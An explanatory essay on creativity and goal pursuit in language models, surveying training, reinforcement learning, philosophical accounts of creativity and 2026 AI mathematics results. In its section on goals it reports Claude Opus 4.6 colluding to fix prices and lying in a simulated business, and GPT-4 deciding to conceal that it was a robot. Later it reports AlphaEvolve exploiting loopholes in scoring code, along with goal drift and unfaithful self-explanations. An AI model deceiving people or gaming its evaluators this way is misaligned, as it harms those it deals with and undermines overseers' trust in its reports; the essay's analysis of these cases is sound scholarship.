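# Creativity and goal pursuit in generative AI models

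## How language models are trained, and where a goal could lie

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, images, code or other material on request. The best known are language models. Developers train these neural networks to assign probabilities to the next piece of text, and usually train them further to follow instructions. People now use them to write poems, look for mathematical proofs and carry out tasks that run for hours. Their output often looks creative, and they often seem to pursue goals. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether either impression is right, partly because writers use the words "creative" and "goal" to mean different things.

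A recent case from mathematics gives both impressions at once. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic and at Harvard, used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to work on the Jacobian conjecture, a problem dating from 1939. The model was at work during the World Cup final, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The conjecture, which Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, states in full, is about polynomial maps: rules that turn a list of n complex numbers into another list of n, using only addition and multiplication. Such a map has a Jacobian determinant, which measures roughly how much the map stretches or shrinks space around each point. Where the determinant is not zero, one can undo the map within a small neighbourhood. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero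 number everywhere, then another polynomial map undoes the whole thing. Alpöge posted a counterexample in three variables, which NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939* (2026) reprinted:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),  y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),  2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The Jacobian determinant of F is −2 everywhere. But Cook points out in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* that F sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), which readers can confirm by substitution. F therefore has no inverse. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) used the proof checker Isabelle to verify the result. The conjecture is still open for two variables.

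The formula is new, mathematicians had long wanted to know whether such a formula existed, and it is what someone trying to refute the conjecture would hope to find. Was the model trying to refute the conjecture, or was only Alpöge? If the model was, where in the system was that goal? Is producing a new and valuable formula enough to count as creative, or does creativity also require an intention, or some understanding of why the map works?

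The counterexample is good evidence of what a model can produce, but poor evidence of how often models produce such results. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) repeats four complaints that Tao has made about announcements of this kind. People announce successes but not failures. They often leave out the number of attempts and the cost. They don't publish the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much a mathematician steered the search. And it is often unclear how much of the solution was already in the training text. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. One system (GPT-6 Astra) solved 3% of them, and the other four solved none.

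### From predicting text to taking actions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, divide the making of a chatbot into two stages. In pretraining, developers train the network on this prediction task, often with trillions of words. In post-training, they turn the resulting "base model" into something people can use.

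During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights to lower a quantity called the loss. For one token, the loss is

loss = −ln p,

where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that in fact came next. If p was 0.25, the loss is 1.39 nats (a nat is the unit that comes with natural logarithms). If p was 0.5, it is 0.69, and at 0.99 it is about 0.01. The training objective, meaning the quantity that training adjusts the network to lower or raise, is the average of these numbers over the training text.

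This objective favours a network whose predictions match the habits of the people who wrote the training text, including their mistakes. Suppose that in this text "she drank a cup of" is followed by "tea" three-quarters of the time and by "coffee" the rest. A network that gives "tea" a probability of 0.75 and "coffee" 0.25 has an average loss of 0.56, the lowest possible. One that gives "tea" 0.95 and "coffee" 0.05 has an average loss of 0.79, because its loss is high whenever the next word is "coffee".

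To write a text, a program draws one token at random according to the network's list of probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the text is finished. The user or developer can set a temperature, which controls how often the program draws less likely tokens. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, the 0.75 for "tea" becomes 0.9; at 2 it falls to 0.63. As the temperature approaches zero, the program always takes the likeliest token. Temperature matters when judging creativity because a surprising word may come more from the random draw than from the network. Chance played no part when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, rhymed "grab it" with "starving rabbit" in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues,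 2025), because the program took the likeliest token at every step.

A base model continues text plausibly, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. Given one question, it may well produce a list of further questions. Developers address this with instruction tuning, which trains the network on example requests paired with good responses. This training usually keeps the same loss as before and changes only the text.

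Reinforcement learning changes the objective. The model produces whole answers, each answer gets a score called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The reward may come from a second network trained on people's rankings of answers, or from a program that checks whether code runs or a sum is right. Training adjusts the model's policy, which is the rule (possibly a random one) for choosing an action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. If "tea" gets a reward of 1 and "coffee" gets 0, the policy with the highest average reward writes "tea" every time, even though a quarter of the original writers preferred coffee.

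Developers often keep the model from going that far by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The penalty is a weight β times how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the standard measure. The best policy then comes from multiplying each old probability by e^(reward/β) and rescaling the results to sum to 1. With β = 1, the probability of "tea" ends up at 0.89.

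The strongest recent models are also trained to write out reasoning before they answer. The network reads these written steps when it computes the next token, so a long calculation no longer has to fit into one pass through the network. Millière and Buckner note that this lets models solve a larger class of problems. They also cite experiments in which the validity of the steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the answer was right, and in which models sometimes did better after training on nonsensical steps. A model's explanation after the fact can be just as unreliable. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described carrying the one. Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation and found two parallel paths, one that approximated the sum and another that worked out its last digit.

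Engineers build an agent by putting a language model in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, such as one to search the web or edit a file. A program runs the command and adds the result to the text, and the model then writes the next command. By choosing tokens, the model can therefore send an email or delete a database. This design does not settle the philosophical question of whether the system is an agent in any richer sense.

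### Five places for a goal

A goal is an outcome that a system selects its actions to bring about. What else a goal requires is disputed, but even this minimal definition is hard to apply without specifying the system. *The persona selection model*, an Anthropic essay on how to understand AI assistants, describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 was told to run a business so as to maximise profit. It colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to lower its costs. Whether profit was the goal depends on whether one is asking about the developer's purpose, the training objective, the network's internal workings, the character that the text portrays, or the task in the prompt.

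Anthropic fairly clearly did not intend its training to produce a price-fixing cartel. The company says it reinforces responses that are helpful, accurate and thoughtful and discourages harmful ones. Developers do try to build their purposes into the network. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* (2026), for example, describes post-training designed to train particular traits and values into the weights. But these purposes belong to the developers, and the finished network can behave in ways they did not intend.

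The training objective is a formula, and the next-token loss does not include profit. A reward could include it, since developers can score a simulated business. Some critics infer from the next-token loss that a language model only predicts tokens. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. The inference leaves out the later stages of training and treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. Whether a network ever adopts its training objective as its own goal is a separate question.

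A goal inside the network would have to be something like a representation of an outcome that steers the choice of tokens towards that outcome. Lindsey and colleagues report something like this on a very small scale. In about half of the poems they investigated, internal activity representing a possible rhyme word appeared before the model began the line. The price-fixing doesn't show whether anything similar happened with profit. Finding a representation of profit wouldn't be enough to show that the model had profit as a goal, either. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a network trained on text can infer the goals of the person likely to have written it and use them to continue the text. A network can do this for both a miser and a saint, so it can represent a goal without having it.

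A goal can clearly belong to the character that the text portrays. Anthropic's essay describes a story by a base model in which David gives his former colleague Linda a lukewarm reference because he wants the same job. The network that wrote the story need not have any such goal. The essay treats the assistant that users talk to as a character in much the same sense, and the business operator in the simulation, read as a character, certainly wanted profit. The essay leaves open whether the network also has agency of its own.

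That leaves the prompt, which explicitly mentions profit. A task in a prompt can also lead to sub-goals that nobody wrote down. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) discusses a safety test in which GPT-4's task required solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The model asked a freelance worker for help, and the worker joked that it might be a robot. Prompted to write down its reasoning, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was one. The task that humans had given the model explains the attempt to deceive, although it did not mention deception. Models can also drift away from the goal in a prompt. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), the experimenters gave agents a goal, had some of them work for a while towards a different one, and then asked them to state the goal they were following. The longer the agents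 had worked towards the other goal, the further their stated goals strayed from the original instruction.

So two people can agree on all the facts, yet one can cite the loss function to deny that Claude Opus 4.6 was pursuing profit, and the other can cite the cartel to say that it was. The same applies to the Jacobian conjecture. Alpöge wanted an answer, and his request set the model's task, but neither fact shows whether any state inside the network had a counterexample as its goal.

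### Best means and best goals

The claim that a model "pursues optimal goals" is also ambiguous, in a different way. It can mean that the model chooses the best means to a goal somebody has already set, or that the model has the best goal. In the business simulation, if the rules let a seller keep the proceeds of a cartel, price-fixing may be close to the best means to profit, but profiting through a cartel is still a bad goal. A model could also have an admirable goal and pursue it badly.

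In either sense, a policy is optimal only relative to a stated objective, meaning that no other policy beats it on that objective. In the cup of tea example, the same network completing the same sentence has a different optimal policy for each of three objectives. Writing "tea" with probability 0.75 is optimal for prediction, writing it every time is optimal for the reward, and writing it with probability 0.89 is optimal for the reward with the penalty. For a longer task, the statement of the objective must also cover which actions are available, what information the system has when it acts, and over what period the results count. The period matters because a seller who maximises this month's profit will treat customers differently from one who maximises profit over ten years.

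Finding the best goal requires a standard for ranking goals, such as human welfare or the developer's own published principles, and people who start from different standards will rank the same goals differently. Experiments can show how well a goal serves a given standard, but choosing the standard is a question for ethics. A model's choice of means to a goal is much easier to test, because an experimenter can write down the objective, work out or estimate the best achievable score, and measure how far the model falls short of it.

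## What makes something creative

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) notes that people, processes and products can all be called creative. Most definitions start with the product. The usual definition in psychology, which Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger set out in 2012, requires a creative product to be original, meaning new or unusual, and effective, meaning useful or appropriate to the task. The effectiveness requirement rules out random strings of letters, which are nearly always new. The Jacobian counterexample is both original and effective.

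Some philosophers doubt that creative things must have value, because a new method of torture can be creative without being good. Berys Gaut answers that it only has to be good of its kind, in this case as a method of torture. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird reply with an elaborate torture device that kills its victims too quickly to make them suffer. They think it could still be creative, even though it fails at its own purpose. The standard definition requires creative things to be effective, which is at least a weaker demand than being good. The price-fixing scheme that Claude Opus 4.6 ran in its simulated business could have met that definition if it had been new.

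The philosopher Margaret Boden adds surprise as a third condition in *Creativity in a Nutshell* (2004), which requires a creative idea or object to be "new, surprising, and valuable". Without surprise, the definition is too broad. The product of two arbitrary ten-digit numbers may well be a number that nobody has written down before, and it is useful to anyone who needs it, but anyone who can do long multiplication can produce it. Patent law similarly requires that an invention not be obvious to someone with ordinary skill in the field. *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously* (Simonton, 2012) bases a quantitative definition with three criteria on the patent requirements. Scoring the criteria also requires a rule for combining the scores. If a worthless idea scores 1 for originality, 1 for surprise and 0 for usefulness, the average is still 0.67. Multiplying the scores gives zero,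 which fits better with the claim that each condition is necessary.

### New to whom?

Newton's calculus was creative whether or not Leibniz developed it first. To allow for such cases, Boden separates ideas that are new to the person who has them, which she calls P-creative (for "psychological"), from ideas that nobody has had before, which she calls H-creative (for "historical"). Every H-creative idea is also P-creative. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Boden credits her with a truly imaginative remark, although Shakespeare made it first. She would give the girl less credit if an adult had encouraged her to speak figuratively and had mentioned sleep, knitting or sleeves.

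A language model's training text almost certainly included *Macbeth*, along with many hints about how to combine ideas, so it is unclear what "new to its maker" means for a model. If it means only that the idea does not appear in the training text, the condition is very easy to meet. In *Precis of The creative mind*, Boden (1994) made up a sentence about deckchairs on a mountain top, three miles from some artificial flowers. Probably nobody had written it before, yet she denies that it is creative, because any competent speaker could produce it with the ordinary rules of English.

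The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner asks instead whether the maker copied the idea. Newton's calculus passes this test because he did not take it from Leibniz. The test suits language models better because it depends on how the output was produced, not just on whether the same words occur elsewhere. But it is much harder to check, since copying comes in degrees and an output may draw a little on thousands of texts.

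In the more radical cases, Boden requires that the person could not have had the idea before. Taken literally, this excludes everything a language model writes, because the network gives some probability to every possible token and so could always have produced any text. It's also unclear what "before" means for a model. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, point out that what happens during one episode of use typically doesn't change the underlying network. Boden was writing about people, who remember what they have thought of, so her definition doesn't settle whether a joke that a model comes up with in a thousand separate conversations is new to it each time or only the first time.

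Historical novelty is therefore the more practical test for a language model, because a model cannot have copied an idea whole from its training text if nobody had ever had the idea. Rediscoveries count for much less than they did with older programs. The BACON programs, which researchers began to develop in the 1970s, found Boyle's law, Ohm's law and Kepler's third law in experimental data. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) treats most of these results as P-creative. A current language model, however, has been trained on textbooks that contain these laws. A fair repeat of the experiment would require a model trained only on text from before the discovery.

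### Combining, exploring and transforming

Boden also distinguishes three ways of producing a creative idea. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. A clear example is Macbeth's description of sleep as knitting up a ravelled sleeve, which works because sleep mends a worried mind as knitting mends a sleeve. Such a combination is surprising because it was always possible but unlikely, like a 100-to-1 outsider winning the Derby.

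The joke program JAPE (1997) is harder to classify. Boden considers it one of the best computer models of combinational creativity, and one of its riddles does combine two familiar words: "What do you call a strange market? A bizarre bazaar." But JAPE works from rules for nine types of joke and a network of over 30,000 entries, which its programmer had labelled for sound, spelling and grammar. One could equally say that it explores a small, tightly defined space of puns.

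Exploratory creativity takes place within a conceptual space, Boden's term for the set of things that the accepted rules of a style or field allow. When Dickens put seven adjectives in front of "sinner" to describe Scrooge, he showed readers a possibility that English grammar had always allowed. Boden also counts the BACON programs as exploratory, but critics have objected that the programmers did the important part by programming them to look for mathematical relationships and try the simplest first. Galileo and his successors had to ask whether mathematics described physical events at all.

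Transformational creativity changes the rules of the space. Euclid's fifth axiom implies that through a point not on a line there is exactly one parallel to that line. Lobachevsky and other mathematicians dropped this axiom and allowed more than one parallel. In the resulting geometry, the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees, which is impossible under Euclid's rules.

The Stanford Encyclopedia gives Schoenberg's atonal music as another example, because he dropped the rule that a piece must begin and end in its home key. But in Boden's own account of the history, this could be seen as the last small step of a long exploration. Early tonal composers allowed few changes of key within a piece. By the late nineteenth century, a single bar might contain many, and listeners could identify the home key only from the beginning and the end. The rule therefore constrained very little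 by the time Schoenberg dropped it.

Boden accepts that exploration and transformation have no clear-cut border, because any change to a rule, however trivial, allows something that the old rules excluded. She suggests counting superficial changes as exploration, but someone must still judge which changes are superficial. The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins goes further and argues that transformation is itself exploration at a higher level, where the things being explored are sets of rules. Boden replies that exploration leaves the initial rules unchanged, whereas transformation alters some of them.

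Her answer works once people agree on the initial rules, but they can describe the same space in different ways. Lobachevsky left the space of Euclidean geometry, but he was also exploring the space of geometries obtained by choosing different axioms. "Transformational" therefore means little until someone specifies the space, and even then it is a matter of degree. The Jacobian counterexample is exploratory relative to the space of polynomial maps, because it overturned a belief about what that space contains without changing what counts as a polynomial map.

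### The same proof, found in two ways

Two people, or a person and a program, can arrive at the same product by very different processes. Boden discusses a geometry program that Herbert Gelernter described in 1963. It proved that a triangle ABC with AB equal to AC has equal angles at B and C. The usual proof draws an extra line from A to the base. Without adding a line, the program compared triangle ABC with triangle ACB, the same triangle with two corners listed in the opposite order. AB equals AC, AC equals AB, and the angle at A is the same in both, so they are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal.

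Written out, the proof that Gelernter's program found is the same elegant proof that the mathematician Pappus gave in the fourth century. Pappus imagined lifting the triangle, turning it over and putting it back in its own outline, which requires a third dimension that Euclid's plane geometry doesn't have. The program had no picture of a triangle and no third dimension. It stored triangles as lists of three letters and found the proof by brute-force search. Boden concludes that Pappus's process was creative and that the program's was "not creative at all".

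Someone who cares only about the proof has no reason to rate the program's version lower, but judging whether the program was creative requires looking at how it worked. Likewise, if Claude Fable 5 found the Jacobian counterexample by trying huge numbers of formulas, the result would be just as new and correct, but Boden's verdict on Gelernter's program would presumably apply to the model too.

Franceschelli and Musolesi build their account of AI agents on a similar division. In their functionalist perspective, creativity depends only on whether the observable results are new, surprising and valuable. Even nature is creative in this sense, since it produces shells and landscapes that people find new, surprising and valuable. The test can give different results for an agent's final product and its individual steps. For example, a chef may invent a new way of cutting carrots that makes no difference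 to the stew.

In their ontological perspective, Franceschelli and Musolesi consider what the creator is like and how it works. They find that agents improve on plain language models because they can assess their own output and try again, and can respond to their surroundings. But they argue that agents still have no interest of their own in a task, do not learn continually from experience, and lack intentions and a personality. Runco similarly now proposes adding authenticity and intentionality to the standard definition, and calls what AI produces "artificial creativity" even when it is original and effective. Whether creativity requires intention is a separate dispute, and someone can consistently hold that a model's outputs are creative without holding that the model is.

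### Can a model break with what it has learned?

Even on the functionalist view, Franceschelli and Musolesi think that language models fall short of the highest form of creativity. A model chooses its words and actions according to probabilities learned from human text. It can therefore combine existing ideas and explore a field up to its edges, but it will not break with the field's accepted understanding unless fine-tuning (further training) pushes it to. Letting an agent write its own tools doesn't help, in their view, because the same language model writes the tools.

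They explain this by how an idea relates to the examples a system has seen. Interpolation fills gaps between examples, and extrapolation continues beyond them in the same directions. Hyperpolation moves in a new direction, as Pappus did when he lifted the triangle out of the plane. They grant that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 derived a new formula in theoretical physics by spotting a pattern in simpler expressions and generalising it, but they class this as closer to extrapolation.

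One weakness of the argument is that it equates probable text with conventional ideas. The training text also records how people broke rules. Boden describes dropping a constraint, and replacing a constraint with its opposite, as general methods for transforming a conceptual space. A model could learn both methods from accounts of Lobachevsky and Schoenberg and apply them in a field where nobody had tried them. The resulting idea could be radical even though every step towards it was a likely continuation of the text.

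The exception for fine-tuning is also large, because developers now give most leading models extensive reinforcement learning. The formula for reward with a penalty illustrates how much this training can change a model. Suppose a model gives a rule-breaking answer a probability of one in a million, and developers give that answer a reward of 1 and every other answer 0. If the penalty weight β is 0.1, the best policy gives the rule-breaking answer a probability of about 2%. If β is 0.05, the probability is 99.8%. In practice, training may never get that far, because it can only reward answers the model produces, and a one-in-a-million answer may never appear. Something also has to recognise the answer as good. These obstacles are serious, but they depend on the training set-up rather than on the system being a language model.

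The evidence from existing systems is thin. In *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) surveyed methods for getting models to propose research ideas and concluded that the methods tend to stay at the combinational or exploratory level. However, they sorted the methods mainly by how they work, rather than by checking the resulting ideas for transformations. For example, they expect a method that feeds retrieved papers to the model to yield combinations, and they describe such assignments as tendencies. Franceschelli and Musolesi themselves call testing for transformational creativity an open and possibly unsolvable problem.

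A more basic reply is that recombination can amount to transformation if it goes deep enough. Boden's account of how Friedrich von Kekulé discovered the structure of benzene supports this. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms. Kekulé reported dozing by the fire and seeing a snake seize its own tail, after which he guessed that benzene was a ring. Boden explains this with an association between snakes and molecules, the distinction between open and closed curves, and the habit of considering the opposite of a rule. None of these was new, but together they changed the rules of organic chemistry.

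Programs can do something comparable with images. In 1991 Karl Sims built a system that showed people twelve images at a time and bred new ones from their favourites. It could nest one image-generating program inside another, and the result inside a third. Boden agrees that this often produced images with no visible resemblance to their ancestors. She doubts that it produced new styles, because a style, like a theory, has to last long enough for someone to explore it, and the next round of nesting could destroy whatever pattern had emerged.

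So the reply works for single ideas, but a transformed space also requires someone to keep the new rule and work with it. Chemists did this for benzene, spending many years exploring the compounds that Kekulé's ring made conceivable. A language model's weights normally don't change when a conversation ends, so a new rule the model finds survives only if a person takes it up or the system saves it where the model will read it again.

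## Creativity as search

Boden denied that Gelernter's geometry program was creative because it found its proof by brute-force search. But anyone who explores a conceptual space is searching it, so her verdict needs some way of telling one kind of search from another. Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, offers one by dividing a creative system into four parts. The universe U contains every possible item, finished or unfinished, including an empty item where a search can start. The rules R determine which items belong to the conceptual space. The traversal strategy T is the creator's technique for getting from the items considered so far to new ones. The evaluation E determines which items are valuable. In simplified notation,

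conceptual space = R(U)

output = E(T*(empty item)),

where T* means applying the strategy over and over and collecting everything it reaches. In the full version T can also draw on R and E, since creators may use the rules and their own taste to decide where to look next.

Boden did not distinguish R from T. Wiggins separates them with the example of an expert organist and a beginner who both try to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach. They share R but differ in T, so the organist finds a convincing harmony at first sight, while the beginner may never find one. Pappus and Gelernter's program likewise found the same proof by different strategies. The framework doesn't settle whether a brute-force strategy can be creative, but it shows that the disagreement is about T.

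Wiggins's framework also distinguishes two ways a search can fail. In the Jacobian problem, R admits the three-variable maps that the conjecture covers, and E accepts any counterexample. If the conjecture had been true, the space would have contained nothing for E to accept, which Wiggins calls conceptual uninspiration. The conjecture was in fact false, so the space did contain a counterexample, but for 87 years mathematicians' techniques didn't reach it. Wiggins calls this generative uninspiration. A searcher usually can't tell which of the two is the problem.

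Exploration keeps R and T fixed, while transformation changes at least one of them. Kekulé changed R when he allowed rings of carbon atoms, but E stayed the same because chemists still judged a structure by whether it explained their data. The beginner who learns the organist's technique changes only T. Wiggins treats transformation as a search at a higher level, which also needs an evaluation, and he suggests using the original E. A new R and T are worth having if they lead to at least one new item that E accepts.

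He doesn't think transformation is always the greater achievement. Changing the rules might allow only one more item, while a search under the old rules might find something nobody else could reach. He also argues that true transformation requires the creator to be in some sense aware of the rules, and he classes lucky rule-breaking as serendipity. This condition is hard to apply to a language model. A model can state the rules of a sonnet, but the rules it states may not be the ones it uses, as with Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59.

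### One sample or five thousand

Ventura, in *A Process-centric Analysis of Modern Generative AI As Computational Creativity*, applies Wiggins's framework to a single answer sampled from a generative model. The rules defining the space of possible outputs (R) and the strategy for searching it (T) both come from the training data. Evaluation (E) is only implicit, because training has built preferences into the weights but nothing checks the finished poem or proof and discards it if it is bad. The people who wrote the training text and the developers who chose what to reward did the evaluating before the user asked for anything.

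Ventura doubts that training on human preferences counts as a separate evaluation step, partly because it probably doesn't apply to the final product. This underrates the training, since reinforcement learning usually scores whole answers. But it scores answers the model gave during training, which doesn't stop the model from giving a bad one later.

Best-of-n sampling adds the missing step. A program draws n answers to the same request, and a checker keeps one that passes. If each answer passes with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one pass is

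1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose each of a program's answers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing a checker. With 5,000 answers, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3%. This works even if no answer is generated with the aim of passing. The program draws the last answer from the same probabilities as the first, and a generator of random strings with the same pass rate would do just as well. The program and checker together select answers because they pass, so the combined system has a goal in the minimal sense, but that goal comes from whoever wrote the checker.

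The result depends heavily on how accurate the checker is. Suppose it also passes 1% of bad answers. Among 5,000 samples, about 5 good answers and 50 bad ones will pass, so an answer picked at random from these has only about a 9% chance of being good. Drawing more samples doesn't improve those odds, because the numbers of good and bad answers that pass grow in proportion.

The formula also assumes that p is known and the same for every problem. If p is 0.002 for half of a set of problems and zero for the rest, the average is still 0.001, but 5,000 samples per problem will solve only half of them.

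### Searches that build on their own results

Independent sampling doesn't build on partial successes. Suppose a solution needs three unrelated ideas, each of which appears in one sample in 1,000. All three appear together in one sample in a billion. But if an evaluator can detect each idea and the system keeps it, about 3,000 samples are enough on average.

Evolutionary program search tries to exploit this. An early example with a language model was Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). The researchers wrote a program with one function left open, and a short evaluator that ran the program and scored the result. The language model received some of the best versions of the function so far and wrote a new one, which the system stored with its score. One task was to choose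 as many points as possible from an eight-dimensional grid, with three positions along each dimension, so that no three points lie on a line (where lines may wrap around the edges). The largest known set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512.

How FunSearch is classified in Wiggins's terms depends on which space is considered. Each function it wrote set the order in which the program tried adding points, so each function was a traversal strategy for the space of point sets. FunSearch therefore changed T for that space, which Wiggins counts as a kind of transformation, but it only explored the space of programs.

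AlphaEvolve (Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) can rewrite whole programs instead of one function. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method. People again supplied the scoring program, and the search will exploit any gap between that program and what they meant. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems for *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and found that it was good at exploiting loopholes in their scoring code.

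AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, shows how evaluation can lead a program to choose an option that its generator rated unlikely. One network, trained first on human games, proposed moves. A search explored where those moves might lead, and a second network estimated the chance of winning from the resulting positions. The program had learned these estimates from games against itself, but the rules of Go determined who had won each game, and the developers chose winning as the target. In March 2016, in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a 37th move that many commentators at first took for a mistake, and it went on to win. The developers reported that the first network had put the chance of a human playing that move at about one in 10,000.

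Move 37 bears on Franceschelli and Musolesi's argument that a model guided by probabilities learned from people won't break with accepted practice. The proposal network rated the move as very unlikely for a human, but the search chose it because the evaluation favoured it. The move was ordinary exploration under the rules of Go, but relative to the habits of professional players it was what Wiggins calls productive aberration, in which a strategy leads outside the accepted space and some of what it finds there is valuable. However, Go has an unusually good evaluator, because every finished game has an undisputed result.

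When a model reasons in writing, the same network usually proposes each step and checks it for errors, then either continues or tries something else. During training, developers supplied much of the evaluation by rewarding correct final answers, but in use the model has to judge its own steps. A misunderstanding that leads it to write a bad step can also lead it to approve that step.

*Universe of Thoughts* (Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani, 2025) turns Boden's three kinds of creativity into separate procedures for written reasoning. The exploratory procedure starts from an existing solution and looks for nearby alternatives under the same rules. The transformational procedure changes the problem's assumptions but keeps its essential requirements, then looks for solutions under the new assumptions. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the transformational procedure did best at designing traffic control for a one-lane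 bridge and an electricity tariff. With a different model, on a benchmark of 100 scientific hypothesis tasks, the exploratory procedure did best, winning 32.7% of its pairwise comparisons, while the next-best method won 25.5%.

These results are suggestive at most. Each method produced ten outputs per design task, and the creativity score averaged novelty and usefulness instead of multiplying them. Another language model was the main judge of the hypotheses. The failures are perhaps more informative. The transformational procedure sometimes found a promising rule change but didn't carry its consequences through to the final hypothesis.

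### What search achieved in mathematics in 2026

Mathematics has a much better checker in Lean, a programming language for proofs that lets a computer verify every step. Adamczewski and Bloom required a Lean proof or disproof for each of their 68 Erdős problems, and a program from Lean's developers checked each one. The program rejects proofs of a slightly different statement and proofs that assume the result. People still had to decide what to prove. Bloom chose the problems, contributors to a Google DeepMind library had already written most of the formal statements, and Bloom reviewed the ones that an automated process wrote.

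GPT-6 Astra's 3% score comes from two problems, each solved in one attempt, for $218 and $247. In the same run it solved a third problem with a disproof, but this cost $405, over the $300 limit. The limit didn't stop Astra because OpenAI hadn't yet published its prices, so the experimenters had metered the run at a cheaper model's prices.

That third problem dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It asks for a set of n whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The powers of two work, since each selection from 1, 2, 4 and 8, for example, gives a different total. Erdős conjectured that the largest number can't be made much smaller than it is in that set, and must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra's construction shows that no such fraction exists.

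Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also reports further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved 5 of the 68 problems, at a total cost of over $220,000. The cheapest successful attempt cost $47, but counting failures, the average was about $44,000 per solved problem, compared with roughly $10,000 in the benchmark run. Tao's complaint about unreported failures therefore matters a good deal for judging costs. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that solving ten problems in August took about $2,000 worth of tokens. It is unclear from the quote whether this includes failed attempts, or attempts at problems that OpenAI left out of the announcement.

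The repeated attempts also show how much p varies between problems. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, but on 56 other problems it failed in all 172 completed attempts. More samples would help with a problem it solves one time in three, but might not help with most of the others. Repetition did produce some variety. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought the six solutions to the first problem contained three distinct arguments.

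Lean almost never accepts a wrong proof, but requiring proofs to be formalised in it can exclude correct ones. An OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture earlier in 2026 took 18 pages. According to Epoch AI, the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to build up a deep result that Lean's library didn't contain. Astra may therefore have found arguments that it couldn't formalise within the budget.

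OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 was much larger and much less controlled. The company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results, but didn't publish the prompts. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model was given roughly 4,000 problems and that the average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. These figures don't give a success rate, because a family can contain several results and OpenAI published only those it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

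Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours of their release. A sign error had broken an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified.

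By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He called on OpenAI to publish the problems the model had failed to solve.

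Independent evidence also suggests that the release contained substantial mathematics. Bloom had picked his 68 problems for their difficulty and interest before OpenAI published anything. By 29 October, Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark page listed 17 of them as solved, many by proofs in OpenAI's release. This is strong evidence that such systems can now solve hard open problems, but it doesn't show how often they succeed or how much people helped.

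Several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of the questions in the release itself, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model also found problems, which the Erdős benchmark can't measure because Bloom and Erdős had already found the problems it uses.

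### Research without a reliable checker

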